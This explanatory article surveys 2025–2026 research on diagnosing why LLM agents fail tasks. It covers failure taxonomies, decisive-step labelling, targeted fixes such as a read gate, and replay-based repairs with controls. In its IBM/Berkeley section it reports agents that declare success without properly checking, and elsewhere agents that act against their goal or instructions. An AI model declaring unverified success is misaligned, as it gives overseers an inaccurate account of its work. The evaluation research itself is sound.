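A fault that is equally common in failed and successful runs probably isn't what separates them. Checking this requires comparing the two groups, but a breakdown of failed runs leaves out the successes. The comparison also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the criteria. Under the all-criteria rule, successful runs have no failed criteria, so every dimension would seem to cause failure.

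In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks with its own test of success. The agent used o4-mini, a 2025 model. GPT-5 then checked each run's log for six kinds of fault, without access to the result.

| Fault | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% | 2.7 |
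| Departed from its plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 1.6 |
| Acted against the goal or instructions | 63.2% | 41.9% | 1.5 |
| Did not notice or recover from an error | 68.4% | 67.7% | 1.0 |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.9 |
| Called a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.7 |

Poor error recovery was just as common in successful runs as in failed ones, though a developer who looked only at the failed runs would start there because it was their most common fault. Losing track of the state was only the third most common fault in failed runs, but it had the highest ratio of frequency in failed runs to frequency in successful ones. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, which the researchers suggest may be because agents that make them are attempting more complex things.

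The percentages imply 19 failed and 31 successful runs, although the paper elsewhere gives 22 and 28. Using the implied counts, agents lost track of the state in 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. But with six faults to test, at least one would show such a gap by chance about 15% of the time, if the faults are independent.

Task difficulty could also explain the gap. A request that involves several bookings gives the agent more to track and more ways to fail for other reasons. Comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task would remove this problem, but the study has only one run per task. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports correlational conclusions, although they write in causal terms that losing track of the state "reduces success probability by 49%" (from 73.5% to 37.5%).

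Their second benchmark, AssistantBench, consists of web research tasks, and the agent succeeded on only 2 of 33. It chose the wrong tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the researchers interpret choosing the wrong tool as a decisive mistake. If those 15 runs had been picked at random from the 33, there would have been a 29% chance that neither success was among them.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared 310 runs in which agents diagnosed computer outages, using MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types originally developed for systems of cooperating agents. One type, repeating a step, appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. Repetition is often sensible in this work, because an engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini-3-Flash repeated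 steps less often in its failed runs than in its successful ones.

Incorrect verification, in which the agent declares success without properly checking, was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it fatal in one part of the article and recoverable in another. A fault can make failure more likely and still occur in many successful runs, so sorting faults into fatal and recoverable may be too crude. Sebin and colleagues recommend that developers require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before letting the agent finish. The comparison is a reason to try this, but it cannot show how many failed runs would then succeed.

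### Locating the decisive step

A fault that is more common in failed runs may still result from an earlier error, so evaluators can also look for the step after which each run could no longer succeed.

Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues published the dataset Who&When for this purpose in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which annotators marked the decisive error, the earliest step where correcting the agent's action would have made the run succeed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best language models of the time found the marked step in fewer than 10% of cases.

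Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the marked step uncertain in 14, some of which had more than one problem. In nine, the agent had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two cooperating agents were both at fault. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

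*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a system that aims to improve accuracy by first simplifying the run. It turns the log into a graph that records each step's purpose, reasoning, action and result. A language model then checks the graph for ten kinds of fault, such as an action that doesn't match its stated purpose, and the system selects the fault that best explains the outcome.

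AgentScope found the exact labeled step in 25% to 38% of the Who&When runs from automatically generated agent systems and in 22% to 26% of those from hand-built ones, depending on the model and whether it saw the correct answer. It clearly helped GPT-4o, which found the step in only 14% to 17% of the automatically generated systems' runs and about 5% of the hand-built systems' runs when it read the whole run in one prompt. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope was no better than the best simpler method. The paper also reports a figure of 77.78%, which counts any answer within three steps of the label as correct. By that standard, GPT-5.1 scored about 79% on the same runs by reading the whole log in one prompt.

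It can be hard to choose which step to blame for a failure. In one run, the annotators marked step 4, where a web-browsing agent opened a page of search results but didn't extract the information it needed. Bi and colleagues consider this a reasonable stage in a search and blame later steps, in which the agent kept clicking on the same page. The run ended when a content filter blocked a request and caused a software error. A breakdown could therefore file this run under data retrieval, looping or harness fault, and the log alone doesn't show which correction would have made the run succeed.

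To get more certain labels, the researchers also inserted known faults into 303 runs that had succeeded. AgentScope found the faulty step in 28% to 35% of them. In 42% to 46%, the fault types it listed included the true one.

In longer runs, a judge may also settle on the first plausible error and leave most of the log unread. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs with a median record of 286,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Human annotators labelled the first error that had consequences in each run. After the judge's first answer, the researchers prompted it three more times to challenge its own conclusion and look at evidence it had not read.

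Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of its answers, rose from 0.471 to 0.608 when it was told to search further, but only to 0.479 when it was just asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either prompt, so the instruction to search further added nothing. On the much shorter runs in Who&When, where the judge had little left to read, the same prompts lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 0.516 to 0.437. Raj and colleagues think the repeated challenges led it to abandon correct answers.

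The extra reading was especially useful for finding faults in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 found 5% of these faults on its first pass and 50% after one further prompt, with no false positives. An evaluator who stopped at the first pass would have blamed the agent for many failures it could not have avoided.

These accuracies measure agreement with labels, except where the researchers inserted the fault themselves. Each annotator's label is an untested prediction about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no label based only on a finished log can distinguish a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. They want evaluators to base claims about causes on experiments in which they change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

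### Changing the agent or its surroundings

The simplest experiment is to change the whole system and rerun the benchmark. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the original MAST paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6% from changes to agents' design. Sebin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on MAST, report gains of at most about 15.6% from manual changes such as better prompts, and up to 53% from larger changes, such as adding an agent that reminds the others what has happened so far.

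These gains show that the changes helped, but a redesign can affect several kinds of failure at once. To connect a gain to one category, an evaluator needs a change that targets that category and little else.

Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested such a change on agents that answer questions by searching a collection of texts. A search returns short snippets, and the agent must call a separate tool to read a full passage. The researchers sorted wrong answers into four buckets, checked in this order:

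1. The agent did not properly inspect the evidence, for example because it read nothing or took its answer from a snippet.
2. The agent read at least one passage that supported the correct answer but still got it wrong.
3. The search never returned a supporting passage.
4. None of the above clearly applied.

This first-failure rule puts each failure in the first bucket it fits, so failures in the first bucket may also have problems that belong in the others. To measure how much skipping the reading mattered, Roh and Han added a rule called READ-GATE. If the agent tries to answer before reading anything, the software rejects the answer and tells it to read a passage. The model and the search tool stay the same. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets.

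| Dataset | Wrong after reading nothing (share of all runs) | Accuracy without the gate | Accuracy with the gate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.3% | 79.6% | 82.8% | 3.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 15.4% | 64.4% | 69.7% | 5.3 |
| MuSiQue | 51.5% | 34.2% | 43.6% | 9.4 |

If skipping the reading had been the only problem in those runs, the gate would have raised accuracy by 9.3, 15.4 and 51.5 points. The actual gains were about a third of that on the first two datasets and less than a fifth on MuSiQue. On the first two, 94% of the forced reads opened a passage that supported the correct answer, so many runs must have had another problem, such as a second passage that the agent never opened. Skipping the reading does cause some failures, but the bucket contains far more failures than the gate can prevent.

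The gate also moved some errors from the first bucket to the second, because an agent that now reads a supporting passage and still answers wrongly counts as having failed after reading. When Roh and Han compared only the questions where the agent read something both with and without the gate, the rate of these errors did not change. A developer who watched only the second bucket might conclude instead that the gate had damaged the agent's reasoning.

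At the medium reasoning setting, where the agent usually read without prompting, the gate did not improve accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered it by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. Each test used only 100 questions, and only the 7-point drop was statistically significant. In all eight 2WikiMultiHopQA cases where the gate turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the agent had run out of steps.

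The researchers also checked whether the gate worked just by giving the model more text. In a control, the software inserted the top search result into the conversation without making the agent call the reading tool. Accuracy changed by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three datasets, well short of the gate's results. Roh and Han suggest that choosing to read a passage makes the agent use it better, though they don't consider this settled. "The agent lacked the text" would therefore be a poor description of the cause, even though the bucket's name seems to imply it.

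Failures also moved between categories in *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025). *Aegis* analysed 142 failed runs, labelled the first part of each that failed, and then redesigned the agents' environments to prevent the common failures. In the medical tasks, for example, agents often retrieved only the first page of a patient's records, so the redesigned tool showed how many records remained. The table shows GPT-4.1's failures on 30 medical tasks.

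| First failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Did not find all the necessary data | 10 | 0 |
| Mishandled a tool's output | 1 | 0 |
| Broke a rule of the task | 0 | 1 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 5 |

The redesign eliminated a category with ten failures, but the total number of failures fell by only six. Song and colleagues explain that agents collected much more patient data after the redesign, and some exceeded the token limit as a result. The diagnosis was largely right, but a developer would have been wrong to expect that fixing the problem behind 10 of the 11 failures would rescue 10 runs.

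The researchers had designed the changes around failures on these same tasks, which may have inflated the result. Across all five types of work and three models, the success rate rose by 11.8 percentage points on the tasks they had analysed and by 7.0 on new ones.

### Repairing a failed run

Changing the whole system can show how many more runs pass, but not which error caused a particular run to fail. To test a suspected error, an evaluator can return to the step where it occurred in the failed run, correct it and let the agent continue from there.

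Ma and colleagues automated this in DoVer. A language model proposes where a run went wrong and edits the plan or an instruction at that point, and the software reruns everything after it. This turned 18% of failed attempts on AssistantBench tasks into successes, and 28% of those on tasks from GAIA, another benchmark for general assistants. Often, any of several edits could repair the same failure.

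A pass after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked, because the agent might have passed on a second try anyway. Suppose an evaluator takes 50 failed runs and reruns each one twice from the same step, once unchanged and once with the suspected error corrected, and that 15 of the unchanged reruns and 25 of the corrected ones pass.

effect of the repair = 25/50 − 15/50 = 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points

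Without the unchanged reruns, the evaluator would credit the repair with all 50 points, because every run had originally failed. The 20 points are a net figure, so the repair might have fixed ten runs, or fixed 13 and broken three that would otherwise have passed. The estimate is also rough, with only 50 runs. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 39 points. Repeating each rerun several times would narrow it.

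The problem gets worse when an evaluator tries several repairs and counts any success. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If the agent has a 30% chance of passing whatever happens at that step, at least one of five runs with useless replacements will pass 83% of the time.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes the missing control. Its agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds for late deliveries. For each of 62 failed runs, a second model chooses one step and a replacement action for it. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action as the control. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

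The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, had a success rate of 55.8% and a score of 51.3 points, so the original actions at the steps it chose led to success only about 4.5% of the time. Replaying the original action at random steps instead led to success 27.7% of the time. Subtracting that rate from Grok 4.7's success rate would have given 28 points instead of 51, so the control has to start from the same step as the repair.

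In one failed run, the agent issued a series of refunds, but the automatic check found that the follow-up email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed different repairs.

| Repair | Step | Successes with the repair | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email (nine models) | 43 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up one particular order (two models) | 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
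| Look up another order (one model) | 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the amount of one refund (one model) | 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Five tries per repair are too few to detect small effects, but the new email clearly helped, and the changed refund probably did harm. In a clinical rubric, the email would count as documentation and looking up an order as data retrieval. Either kind of repair seems able to make this run succeed, so the failure has no single correct dimension.

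Agreeing with others about the decisive step is also different from being able to repair it. Canale and Soulis tried scoring each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first by this measure but eighth on repairs. (None of the differences in repair score between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.)

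### What a successful repair leaves open

If a repair beats the unchanged rerun, the evaluator knows that the change helps, but not that its absence was the only cause of the failure. Different repairs can rescue the same run, as in the earlier example of 100 failed runs. The absence of the change may not be the original cause either. If an agent misreads a laboratory result and prescribes the wrong dose, a final check of every dose might rescue the run, but the misreading caused the wrong dose.

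An unsuccessful repair doesn't rule out the suspected cause either, because the run may contain a second fatal error or the repair may come too late. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about experiments that correct what the agent sees but leave the damage in place. For example, if an evaluator deletes a mistaken order from the agent's messages but not from the patient's record, the agent continues in a situation that could never have arisen naturally.

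A repair that reveals the answer to the agent would rescue many runs regardless of what had gone wrong. Canale and Soulis guard against this by allowing only one replacement action and deleting free-text fields, such as the reason for a refund, so the model that makes the repair can't pass advice to the agent.

Finally, the restored run has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a simulator in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved the simulator at 24 points and restored five copies of each. Comparing the copies with one another revealed no problem, because they always agreed. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the state of the random-number generator that decided when a tool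 would fail. When that state was also restored, the copies matched the original in all 24 cases.

These mismatches never changed the final grade in their test, but the fixed script always retried failed calls, and an agent might react differently. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed came with a report of how closely restored runs matched the originals. In ReplayRCA, the software repeats every earlier action and confirms that each result is identical before it makes the repair.

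To test a whole dimension, an evaluator could apply the same kind of repair to runs with different labels. If correcting the order of actions helps runs that failed on temporal sequencing much more than it helps other failed runs, the label carries information about the cause. If it helps both groups equally, the label is a poor guide to which runs need the repair.

Canale and Soulis report a similar comparison. In 33 of their 62 failures, some of the necessary information was in images, and in 17 of those the agent had never opened an attachment. Repairs raised the success rate by an average of 50 points in those 17 runs and by 28 points in the other 16. Failures in which the agent never opened an attachment therefore seem easier to fix, often by making the agent look. The evidence is limited because the groups are small and the repairs varied from run to run.

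Such tests need failures that happen consistently, which strong agents may not produce. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of a set of refund tasks on the first attempt. Out of 210 attempts, only three failures recurred when the agent restarted from scratch. When they replayed those three with the original actions, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, which left very little room for a repair to improve the result.
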